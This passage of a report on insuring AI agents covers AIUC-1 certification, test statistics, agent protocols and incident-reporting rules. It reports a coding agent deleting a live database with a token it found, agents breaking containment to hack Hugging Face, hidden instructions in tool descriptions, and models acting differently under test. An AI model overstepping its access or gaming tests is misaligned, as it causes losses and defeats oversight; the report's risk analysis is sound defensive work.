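Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a job needs all three, a person or some other dependable check should approve what the agent does. The invoice agent, as first described, has all three. The company could accept invoices only from verified suppliers, remove the agent's access to bank details, or have a clerk approve every outgoing message.

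An insurer could apply the rule by asking three yes-or-no questions, without running any tests, but the rule leaves out many risks. The PocketOS agent had only two of the three properties when it deleted the database. It could reach sensitive systems and change them, but no outsider had planted anything in its task. An agent with no private data can also do damage if a stranger's message persuades it to order 10,000 units of a product. AIUC-1 limits each of these powers separately, but none of its requirements limits the combination.

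AIUC-1 also makes some of the stronger safeguards optional. Under each requirement, it lists what a company "should" do and what it "may" do. For D003, a company "should" restrict an agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions. It "may" also require human approval for sensitive operations, which AIUC describes as a supplemental control. An agent could therefore hold the certificate without human approval, which is close to the rule Crane proposed after the deletion. C009, the requirement that users can pause or stop an agent, is also optional.

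### How AIUC-1 certification works

Certification begins with deciding which agent to assess. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most freedom to decide, the most sensitive data, or the worst consequences if they fail, but each company makes the final choice. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company also decides what counts as one and which tools and data are part of it. A software firm could certify its support agent and leave out the coding agent that can change its live systems.

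AIUC then compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements and helps it close the gaps. During the technical testing that follows, testers try to make the agent invent answers, obey planted instructions, misuse its tools and leak data. The certifier LRQA says there are thousands of simulated attacks per quarter. The company fixes the weaknesses the tests reveal.

An accredited auditor gathers the evidence, compares it with the requirements and writes a report. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers these audits, sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Schellman estimates that the audit process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Fin, which makes customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. Sensiba announced its full accreditation only in November 2026, so the number of accredited auditors is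 still growing.

The certificate lasts twelve months, and the company must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it. AIUC currently runs these tests itself. It also wrote the standard and sells insurance to certified companies, which gives it a conflict of interest. According to LRQA, certification made possible an insurance policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents.

The quarterly test can show whether the agent obeys a planted instruction, but the yearly auditor has to check whether anyone has assigned responsibility for a breach, because testers cannot tell that from the agent's behaviour. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests looking closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, since documents alone can be enough to meet them.

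The requirements have moved towards coding agents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 requirements that were in force in January 2026, and the July release has two more. A008 covers detecting credentials, such as passwords and API tokens, in what users type, keeping them out of the code an agent writes, and storing them so that the agent gets each one only when it needs it. B010 covers the safety of the code. For example, an agent should use well-tested login components instead of writing its own, and check that any outside software package it recommends exists.

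Some smaller changes go in the same direction. The January list limits an agent's data "collection", and the July release limits its data "access", based on the task, the user's role and the agent's own role. A requirement to log model activity became one to log AI system activity.

A008 probably would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The agent found a token in an unrelated file, while the new requirement mainly covers credentials that users give to the agent and those that end up in its code. B006 would have been more useful, since software that restricted the agent to approved services could have blocked its command to Railway, depending on which services PocketOS had approved. AIUC similarly advises financial regulators that a supplier's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the product safely.

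### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an agent goes through 5,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails rarely will often get through 5,000 tests by luck. If the probability of failure in each test is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 5,000 times. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

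(1 − p)^5000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006

This gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.06% per test, or one failure in 1,670 tests. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer. If the agent then handles 400,000 similar tasks, a failure rate of 0.06% would mean about 240 failures.

The agent may fail less often than the bound allows, or never fail at all. An insurer needs an average failure rate to set a premium, and the test result alone cannot supply one. Laplace's formula estimates the rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean tests, which gives 80 failures in 400,000 tasks. But the formula assumes that, before the tests, every failure rate from zero to 100% was equally likely. An insurer who already knew that similar agents rarely fail would estimate a lower rate.

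Whether 240 failures would matter depends on what each one costs. If the agent answers questions about refunds and a wrong answer costs $50, the total would be $12,000. If a failure means a deleted database and a $500,000 loss, the total would be $120 million, so the same clean result is reassuring for the first agent but close to useless for the second. Lowering the bound to ten failures in 400,000 tasks would take about 120,000 clean tests, far more than the thousands that LRQA describes. Four quarters of 5,000 clean tests would lower it to about 60, if the agent stayed the same all year.

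Tests are better at distinguishing safer agents from riskier ones than at proving that any one agent is safe. Suppose careful firms' agents fail once in 50,000 tasks, careless firms' agents fail once in 2,000, and an agent must complete 5,000 tests without failure to pass. About 90% of the careful firms' agents would pass, compared with about 8% of the careless firms' agents, so the test would be about as accurate as the certificate in the earlier insurance example. But if the careless firms' agents failed once in 20,000 tasks, 78% of them would pass, and the test would hardly separate the two groups.

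### When the tests do not resemble the work

All these figures assume that the tests are independent and similar to real tasks, but test suites often meet neither assumption. Testers commonly write a set of scenarios and generate many versions of each. If the 5,000 tests are 50 scenarios in 100 versions, and the agent behaves the same way in every version, the suite provides only as much information as 50 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 5.8%, or about 23,000 failures in 400,000 tasks.

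After repairs, a new set of tests shows more about an agent than a repeat of the old one. Suppose an agent fails three of 5,000 tests, the company fixes the faults, and the agent then passes all 5,000. Because the engineers already knew the tests, the result is evidence that those three faults are gone, but much weaker evidence that there are no others.

Adversarial testers deliberately look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so their tests differ from ordinary work. Suppose that 2% of their attacks succeed. Applying that rate to all 400,000 tasks would give 8,000 failures, which makes the agent look much worse than it is, because most customers are not attacking it. If one task in 1,000 is an attack, there are 400 attacks, and a 2% success rate means eight failures.

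Testing can also make the agent look better than it is. Testers work with a limited budget and often with known methods, while a criminal can study one product for weeks. Once an attack works, the criminal can repeat and share it, so all 400 attacks might succeed instead of eight. News of a working attack will also attract more attackers. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an ordinary test result may be too good.

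A change of model can raise or lower the failure rate. A newer model may invent fewer answers and resist more attacks, which would make last quarter's results too pessimistic, but it may also fail at something the old model did well. AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval and to run its own tests before making them. The outside test, however, may be up to three months away, and an agent with 400,000 tasks a year would handle about 100,000 in that time.

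AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change big enough to need approval. If performance means the share of tasks the agent gets right, this threshold is loose for an agent that rarely fails. A fall from 99% to 90% would not reach the threshold, even though the agent would fail ten times as often. An insurer would do better to track the failure rate.

New tools can raise the cost of a failure without changing how often failures happen, as when an airline connects its support agent to the payment system. Removing a tool or adding a confirmation step lowers that cost, so the old test results overstate the risk. AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after any important change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, and retest only the affected parts if the firm can show that the rest is unchanged. This is hard to show for a model change,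 because all of the agent's answers and actions depend on the model.

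## Interoperability standards: connecting, identifying and authorising agents

The damage an agent can do depends largely on which systems it can reach, and protocols make it much easier to connect an agent to new systems. Software is interoperable if products from different makers can work together without custom code for each pair. A company with 5 agents and 20 business systems might need 100 custom connections. If all the agents and systems follow the same protocol, it needs 25 pieces of connecting software, one for each agent and each system.

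Protocols matter to anyone pricing risk because, besides connecting agents, they carry names, permissions and records. Before a loss, an insurer wants to know how much an agent could spend or delete, and afterwards, which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Protocols can help answer both questions, but they do not improve an agent's decisions.

### One purchase, from stock check to payment

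Suppose a new hotel in Boston tells its purchasing agent to buy 200 bath towels for at most $3,000. The agent checks the hotel's stock, places an order with a British supplier's agent and pays by card.

The agent reaches the stock system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The agent's model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and sends a request, and the server returns the result. MCP recommends logging these requests, but keeping the log is up to the hotel. A good log would record that at 9:02 the agent asked for the number of bath towels and the server returned zero.

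MCP relies on a standard called OAuth to control access, as *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains. OAuth lets you allow a calendar app to read your email without giving it your password. The app gets a token that permits some actions and not others. A valid token is evidence that the hotel granted access to the stock system, but not that the stock figures are right or that a tool works as described. The 2025 versions of MCP also made authorisation optional, so an insurer learns little about who can get in from the fact that a company uses MCP.

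The hotel's agent then contacts the supplier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a short file that lists its agent's skills, web address and accepted login methods. The hotel's agent reads the card, logs in and sends its order. The supplier's agent can open a numbered task and report its progress, such as whether it is working or needs more information. Both companies can keep the same record of the messages, but neither has to reveal its agent's instructions, tools or reasoning.

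The supplier can digitally sign its Agent Card. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The hotel still has to find out whether the supplier is honest and solvent, and whether its agent has authority to agree a discount.

The supplier needs to know that the agent acts for the hotel. This takes identification (which agent is it?), authentication (is it really that agent?) and authorisation (what may it do?). Many users skip all three by giving the agent their own password, which has become a common way of giving agents access, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. If the hotel's purchasing manager did this, the supplier's log would name the manager as the buyer, whether or not the manager knew about the order. That undermines what security engineers call non-repudiation, meaning that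 people cannot credibly deny what they did.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. The tools for this already exist or are in development:

- An ordinary "bearer" token works like cash, since anyone who holds it can use it. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the sender must also prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.
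- Rich Authorization Requests allow narrower permissions. The agent's token could cover one towel order of up to $3,000 from this supplier, instead of purchasing in general.
- Transaction Tokens, still in development, carry permissions along a chain of agents and help to narrow them at each step. If the hotel's agent asks another agent to compare prices, that agent should be able to read catalogues but not place orders.

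Even if all of this works, the supplier learns only that the manager authorised the agent to buy towels, not whether the manager would have approved these particular towels.

For payment, the hotel could use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has approved. In the original version, a manager who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy alone, the manager signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as "bath towels, at most $3,000". The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

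The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell approved agents from unknown bots.

After the purchase, a signed mandate is good evidence of what the hotel approved and how much it agreed to spend. It cannot prove that the manager read the terms carefully or that the towels arrived. The parties may also disagree about what an intent mandate in ordinary language means, for example how large a towel must be to count as a bath towel. In a dispute, the card network's rules and the contract of sale, rather than the mandate, determine who pays.

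### Who runs the protocols

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and by October 2026 it hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, while Visa and Mastercard control their own schemes.

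These protocols are still changing a lot. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 dropped the opening exchange that set up a session between an agent and a server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. This makes it easier to spread requests across many servers, but no session groups the requests any more, so the hotel has to link them itself if it wants a complete trace of the purchase. An insurer therefore needs to know which version a company uses and which optional features it has turned on.

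China's government has gone further in setting standards. In June 2026 it released seven national standards for how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The market regulator plans to make the standards on agents' identity codes mandatory and to write others on auditing agents and on transactions between them (付, 2026, *破解“信息孤岛”难题 智能体互联系列7项国家标准发布*, *Science and Technology Daily*). If the identity code standards become mandatory, insurers in China could expect agents to have a standard identity, which American insurers would have to ask for.

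### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government's work in this area is voluntary. On 17 February 2026 a centre at NIST launched a programme to make agents secure and interoperable, as described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Its three parts appear in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026):

1. **Industry standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
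2. **Open protocols.** NIST works with developers to remove barriers to interoperability, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
3. **Research.** NIST studies how to identify and authenticate agents, and develops security tests to inform protocol design and help consumers compare products.

The security tests may prove the most useful part of the initiative for insurers, who lack comparable results. The initiative has made more visible progress on identity than on these tests.

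The paper by Booth and colleagues, published on 5 February, shortly before the launch, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides OAuth, the candidates include SPIFFE, which gives each piece of running software its own cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which could create, update and cancel agents' identities across many systems. The project would look at how to tell agents from people, limit what they can do, link their actions to a user, log those actions and track where their data came from.

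Many of the paper's questions to the public are ones an insurer would ask. They include how a company can give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can fully predict what that will be, and how it can keep a tamper-proof record of the agent's actions and intentions.

The proposed project covers agents inside a company and, at least at first, excludes external agents from untrusted sources. In the towel purchase, it would help the hotel control its own agent's access to the stock system, but it would not help the supplier decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent that claims to act for a hotel in Boston.

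Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the NCCoE paper drew more than 600 formal responses. One of them, The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed requiring agents to hold a behavioural safety certificate for sensitive work, with a link to insurance underwriting. NIST drew on the comments for its August post but did not include insurance. SpruceID, an identity software company, also sent comments to NIST, asking for authorisation policies to carry digital signatures so that any system could check them independently. In response to a separate NIST request for information on securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

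In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). Revocation matters for agents because a token can otherwise stay valid after the task it was issued for ends.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gave ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including collecting and keeping evidence after an incident. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions against its operator's rules or security measures without instructions from the operator or an attacker. To apply that definition, investigators need records of who instructed the agent. Later that month, Booth's *Design Tenets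 for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series of posts begun in August.

NIST still has no identity standard that an agent could pass or fail. In mid-November 2026, the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in place of AI.) The centre had released a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, but was still seeking advice on whether to build a demonstration.

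NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that it may influence purchasing requirements, supplier checks and, in regulated industries, what supervisors expect. For now, an insurer can ask whether a company follows specific practices from these documents, but it cannot ask for a NIST certificate.

### How protocols reduce losses

Permission limits have the most direct effect on price. An agent that places 10,000 orders a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes ten bad orders. If it can use the company's whole $100,000 credit line, a single bad order could cost $100,000. With a limit of $3,000 per order, all ten together would cost at most $30,000.

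The limit per order does not help much if the agent gets stuck and repeats itself. Forty $3,000 orders in one night could still cost $120,000, so the company also needs a daily limit. A daily limit of $6,000 would stop the agent after two full-sized orders. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because an agent may not follow its prompt. PocketOS's agent deleted the database even though its prompt had a rule against destructive actions.

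Agent identities and logs affect who pays for a loss, because an insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. If better records raised the chance of recovering a $100,000 claim in full from 10% to 40%, the insurer's average net cost would fall from $90,000 to $60,000, before legal fees. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This report is much easier to write if each agent has its own identity.

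But good records are worth little if the company at fault has limited its liability by contract. Under Anysphere's standard terms, a firm paying $200 a month can recover at most $1,200. If the insurer can recover no more than the firm could, raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 40% is worth only $360 on average. Subrogation also moves a loss from one company to another without reducing it. It prevents future losses only if the prospect of paying leads the company at fault to fix the problem.

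Common interfaces make suppliers easier to replace. According to EconoTimes, Open Responses, a new Agentic AI Foundation project, gives applications a common way to exchange requests and answers with different model providers. Suppose a deployer loses $10,000 a day when its model provider goes out of business. If it can switch in two days instead of three weeks, it loses $20,000 instead of $210,000. But the new model would need fresh tests, which a company switching in a hurry may not have time to run.

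Investors may value easy switching between agent suppliers differently depending on which companies they own. It makes a deployer safer by reducing its dependence on its suppliers, but it could lower an agent developer's expected profit because customers can leave more easily.

### How protocols spread weaknesses

The easiest way to connect an agent is often insecure. NIST describes companies giving agents long-lived API keys because this is the fastest way to start a trial. These keys typically give broad access, do not prove who is using them, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs into an obstacle may find one and use it, as PocketOS's agent did with a token it found in an unrelated file.

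*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that saves time by letting its purchasing agent use an existing account with broad powers. Within two weeks the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat records, pieces of prompts and tool logs, but no single record that explains what happened. The example shows how reusing an account can both increase a loss and make it harder to trace.

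Easy connections can also create dangerous combinations. One MCP server might let an agent read incoming email, another open customer records, and a third send messages. Each may be reasonable by itself, but together they give the agent all three properties in Meta's rule of two, and an attacker's email could lead it to send out customer data. If different employees added the servers, perhaps nobody decided that the agent should have all three.

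Researchers and companies have documented several kinds of weakness in MCP software:

- A malicious server can hide instructions in the description of a tool. The model reads the description in order to choose a tool, so it may follow the instructions too.
- A connector can change after a company has approved it. In September 2025, researchers found that an update to an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark secretly copied outgoing messages to an outside address.
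- A server that several customers share can mix up their data. In June 2025, the work-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another.
- Flaws in the software that connects agents to servers have allowed attackers to run commands on users' computers.

Most of these are faults in particular products, and an update can fix them without changing the protocol. Hidden instructions are harder to fix, because the model has to read the descriptions to do its job. A flaw in widely shared protocol software could also affect many policyholders at once.

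Asking a person to approve each step is only a partial solution. NIST warns that users who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so the approvals in the log mean very little. MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, such as a delivery date. A malicious server could use it to ask for a password, and MCP's rules include a warning against using it for sensitive information.

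### Two accurate logs and a mistaken trade

Suppose the Boston hotel opens on 5 March 2027 and needs its towels the day before. Its agent orders 200 bath towels for $2,800, with delivery by "03/04/2027". In American usage this is 4 March, but the British supplier's agent reads it as 3 April and accepts. Both agents have valid credentials, the price is within the mandate, and both logs contain the same messages.

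The hotel opens without the towels, spends $9,000 on emergency replacements and refunds $31,000 to guests. The spending limit worked as intended, but the hotel loses $40,000, more than 14 times the price of the order.

The records show which agents took part, that each had authority to trade, what they wrote and when, and that nobody altered the messages. Without them, the two companies might have spent months arguing about whether the order was genuine. But the records cannot establish which date the companies agreed on, or whether they agreed on one at all. A log of each agent's reasoning might prove that the hotel's agent meant 4 March, but the supplier never saw that reasoning.

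A more detailed standard could have prevented this mistake by requiring the order form to use the international date format, 2027-03-04, which both agents would have read the same way. Standards can define dates, units and currencies precisely, but "bath towel" and "good quality" are much harder to define, and agents are useful partly because they can trade in ordinary language.

If the companies cannot agree, a court may have to decide whether the order is binding. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, automated orders traded with B2C2's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that they were binding. Since the programs had no knowledge, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, and found that the programmer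 had not known of any mistake. That reasoning relied on the programs always producing the same output from the same input. An AI agent may not do so, and nobody at the hotel or the supplier wrote a rule for reading dates, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count.

The hotel and the supplier could avoid much of this uncertainty with a contract. They could agree that the sender bears the cost of an ambiguous order, that the supplier must confirm the delivery date in words, or that either side can correct a mistake within 24 hours. They could also limit what the loser pays. If the supplier's liability is capped at the price of the order, the hotel can recover only $2,800 even if it wins, and the hotel or its insurer must cover the other $37,200.

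## Reporting standards: incidents, logs and usage

The logs in the hotel's dispute help settle one loss. To insure many more hotels, an insurer also needs to know how often such losses occur, how large they are, and how much work the agents did over the same period.

Companies report on their agents in three ways. They send incident reports to an authority or a shared database after an agent causes harm or nearly does. They keep logs, which investigators may need later. They also publish documents about an agent's safety, such as test results, which a customer or insurer can read before anything goes wrong. Incident reports can show the number and cost of losses, but the amount of agent activity usually has to come from logs.

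A count of incidents means little without the number of tasks the agent handled. Suppose one support agent caused 12 incidents in 10,000 tasks last year, and a rival product caused 60 in 3 million. The first failed once in about 830 tasks and the second once in 50,000. If each failure cost $500 for the first agent and $20,000 for the second, the expected loss per 1,000 tasks is $600 for the first and $400 for the second. A firm would therefore be cheaper to insure if it used the second agent for the same work, even though that agent had more incidents and each one cost more.

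Incident counts also depend on how carefully people look for failures. Trout and colleagues point out that agents often fail silently, continuing to run while producing plausible but wrong results. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but an agent could enter one invoice in 500 under the wrong supplier for months before anyone notices. A company that checks carefully could therefore report more incidents than a careless one.

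### What the law makes companies report

European and American lawmakers now require some AI companies to report serious incidents. The lawmakers mainly want early warning of disasters, but insurers also need records of ordinary losses.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance tries to clarify them and includes a reporting template. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

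Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's reporting deadlines, which run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. The provider must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Updates matter for pricing because first estimates of a loss are often wrong, as when PocketOS's data seemed lost on a Saturday but was recovered by Monday.

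The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even before anyone is harmed, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

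The $1 billion threshold leaves out almost all the losses an insurer would cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

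New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Illinois has the same deadline. From 2028, it will also require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year and publish a redacted copy of each audit. Insurers may learn more from those audits than from the incident reports, which Illinois keeps confidential.

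The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary format with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that databases in different countries can record the same things. The European Commission wants to align its approach with this framework.

| Rule or format | Who reports | What | When | To whom | What insurers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Very little |
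| EU general-purpose AI code | Providers of the most capable models who sign it | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office | Very little |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
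| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; law enforcement or public safety agencies in the 24-hour cases | Anonymous yearly summary |
| OECD framework | Anyone who chooses to | AI incidents of any size | No deadline | No fixed recipient | Whatever the database publishes |

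SB 53 exempts individual reports from public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. KPMG lists a similar exemption in Illinois but none in New York, so an insurer might learn more by filing a records request in New York.

Even full access to California's incident reports would not be enough to set a price. SB 53 requires each report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the cost of the incident or how much the model was in use.

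The deletion of PocketOS's data probably fell outside all the mandatory rules for high-risk systems and catastrophes. Under the EU code, a model provider might have had to decide whether a small company losing its data for three days was "serious harm to property". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Insurers would gain more from a lower threshold for reporting than from a shorter deadline, because they set most prices once a year.

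### Incidents per unit of use

Road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for AI from public data. They estimated that between 2023 and 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%.

At 100% annual growth, incidents quadruple in two years. At 350% annual growth, usage rises to 20.25 times its starting level (4.5 × 4.5). Incidents per unit of use therefore fall by about 80%, since 4 divided by 20.25 is 0.198. The unrounded totals, 3.77 and 19.26, give almost the same result.

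The total number of incidents still rose almost fourfold. A company whose use grew at the average rate would have had about four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, even though each task had become safer. An insurer charging it the same annual premium throughout would have lost money. The estimate also leaves out the size of losses. If the average loss had grown fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use would be the same as in 2023.

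The incident figure averages four sources: lawsuits over generative AI, safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, and a public database built largely from news stories. The usage figure combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models. If any one source is left out, incidents per unit of use still fall by 69% to 89%, depending on which one.

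That check cannot detect a problem most of the sources share, such as under-reporting. If half of all incidents came to light in 2023 but only a tenth did in 2025, the apparent improvement would be due entirely to the drop in reporting. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown in the public database because AI failures are no longer news. Companies also have good reason not to disclose their own agents' failures.

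Other biases make the improvement look too small. The companies' disclosures include harm they prevented, for example by banning an account, and a company that invests in detection will find more abuse. Spending understates the growth in use if prices fall. The amount of text processed overstates that growth, because newer models produce a lot of extra text while reasoning.

At a single company, OpenAI, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined estimate implies an average fall of 56% a year. Better detection may explain much of the difference, but the comparison is a reason not to rely on the 80% figure.

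The estimate is also mostly about chatbots. Banned accounts, reports of child abuse material and copyright lawsuits reveal little about how often a coding agent deletes a database. The estimate is reasonable evidence that reported problems have grown more slowly than use, but with only three yearly figures and such mixed sources, it would be a poor basis for a discount on an agent's premium. AIUC, which led the work, also has a commercial interest in agents being insurable.

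### What developers publish about their agents

An insurer without loss data could start with what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight categories.

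Test results were especially rare. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's abilities and risks. Developers more often publish a card for the underlying model, but an insurer can learn little from it about what the agent can do with its tools and permissions.

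Some disclosures look reassuring but don't help set a price. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, had undergone a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. HubSpot named the testing firm but gave no method or results. Agents for businesses, whose failures commercial insurers are most likely to cover, had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

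A developer may have done testing that the index does not record. The researchers used only public sources and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An insurer can ask for private test reports before offering a policy, so it may have much more information than the index contains. The index also leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

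Logs were more common than test results, but many agents lacked them. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six gave summaries of their reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For 12 agents, users could not monitor their usage or got a notice only when they reached a limit. A deployer of one of these 12 may be unable to tell an insurer how many tasks the agent performed.

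Outsiders have even more trouble tracing actions to an agent. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a shop that receives 500 false orders may not know that an agent placed them, let alone which one. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

### A record of one deleted database

Trout and colleagues list what a shared incident database should contain, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any technical evidence. Applied to PocketOS, with some additions for pricing, a useful record might look like this:

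| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | One number for all reports of the same event |
| Summary | A coding agent deleted a live database and its attached backups during a routine task |
| Dates | Deletion on 24 April 2026; recovery by 27 April |
| System | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, with the exact version and settings |
| Access | A token that could delete data at the cloud host |
| Safeguards | A rule in the prompt; no confirmation step and no enforcement by software |
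| Causes | Credential mismatch, excessive permissions, and a wrong guess about which copy the command would affect |
| Harm | 30-hour outage; the deployer's customers lost access to bookings |
| Loss | First estimate and final cost, split into repair work, lost income and claims by others (not public) |
| Activity | Tasks in the past year in which the agent could reach live systems (not public) |
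| Evidence | The agent's trace and the host's log, with a note of who holds them |

The entries on access and safeguards would let an insurer compare this loss with others. If, say, 40 of 50 deletions involved a token with excessive permissions, narrower tokens would be an obvious thing to check for. But the insurer would also need to know how common such tokens are among firms that had no deletions. If 80% of all firms have them, the 40 cases are no evidence that the tokens raise the risk.

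Usage figures are also misleading if only firms that have incidents report them. Suppose 1,000 firms each give an agent 20,000 tasks in a year, and ten of them each lose a database. The true rate is ten losses in 20 million tasks. If only those ten firms report their usage, the rate appears to be ten losses in 200,000 tasks, which is 100 times too high. Firms therefore need to report usage regularly, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

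A shared incident number also prevents double counting. Without one, an insurer, PocketOS and Cursor's developer could all report the deletion, and an anonymous database might count it three times. Trout and colleagues found four disputes that appeared twice even in a carefully maintained database of 415 AI lawsuits.

### Whether companies should pool their data

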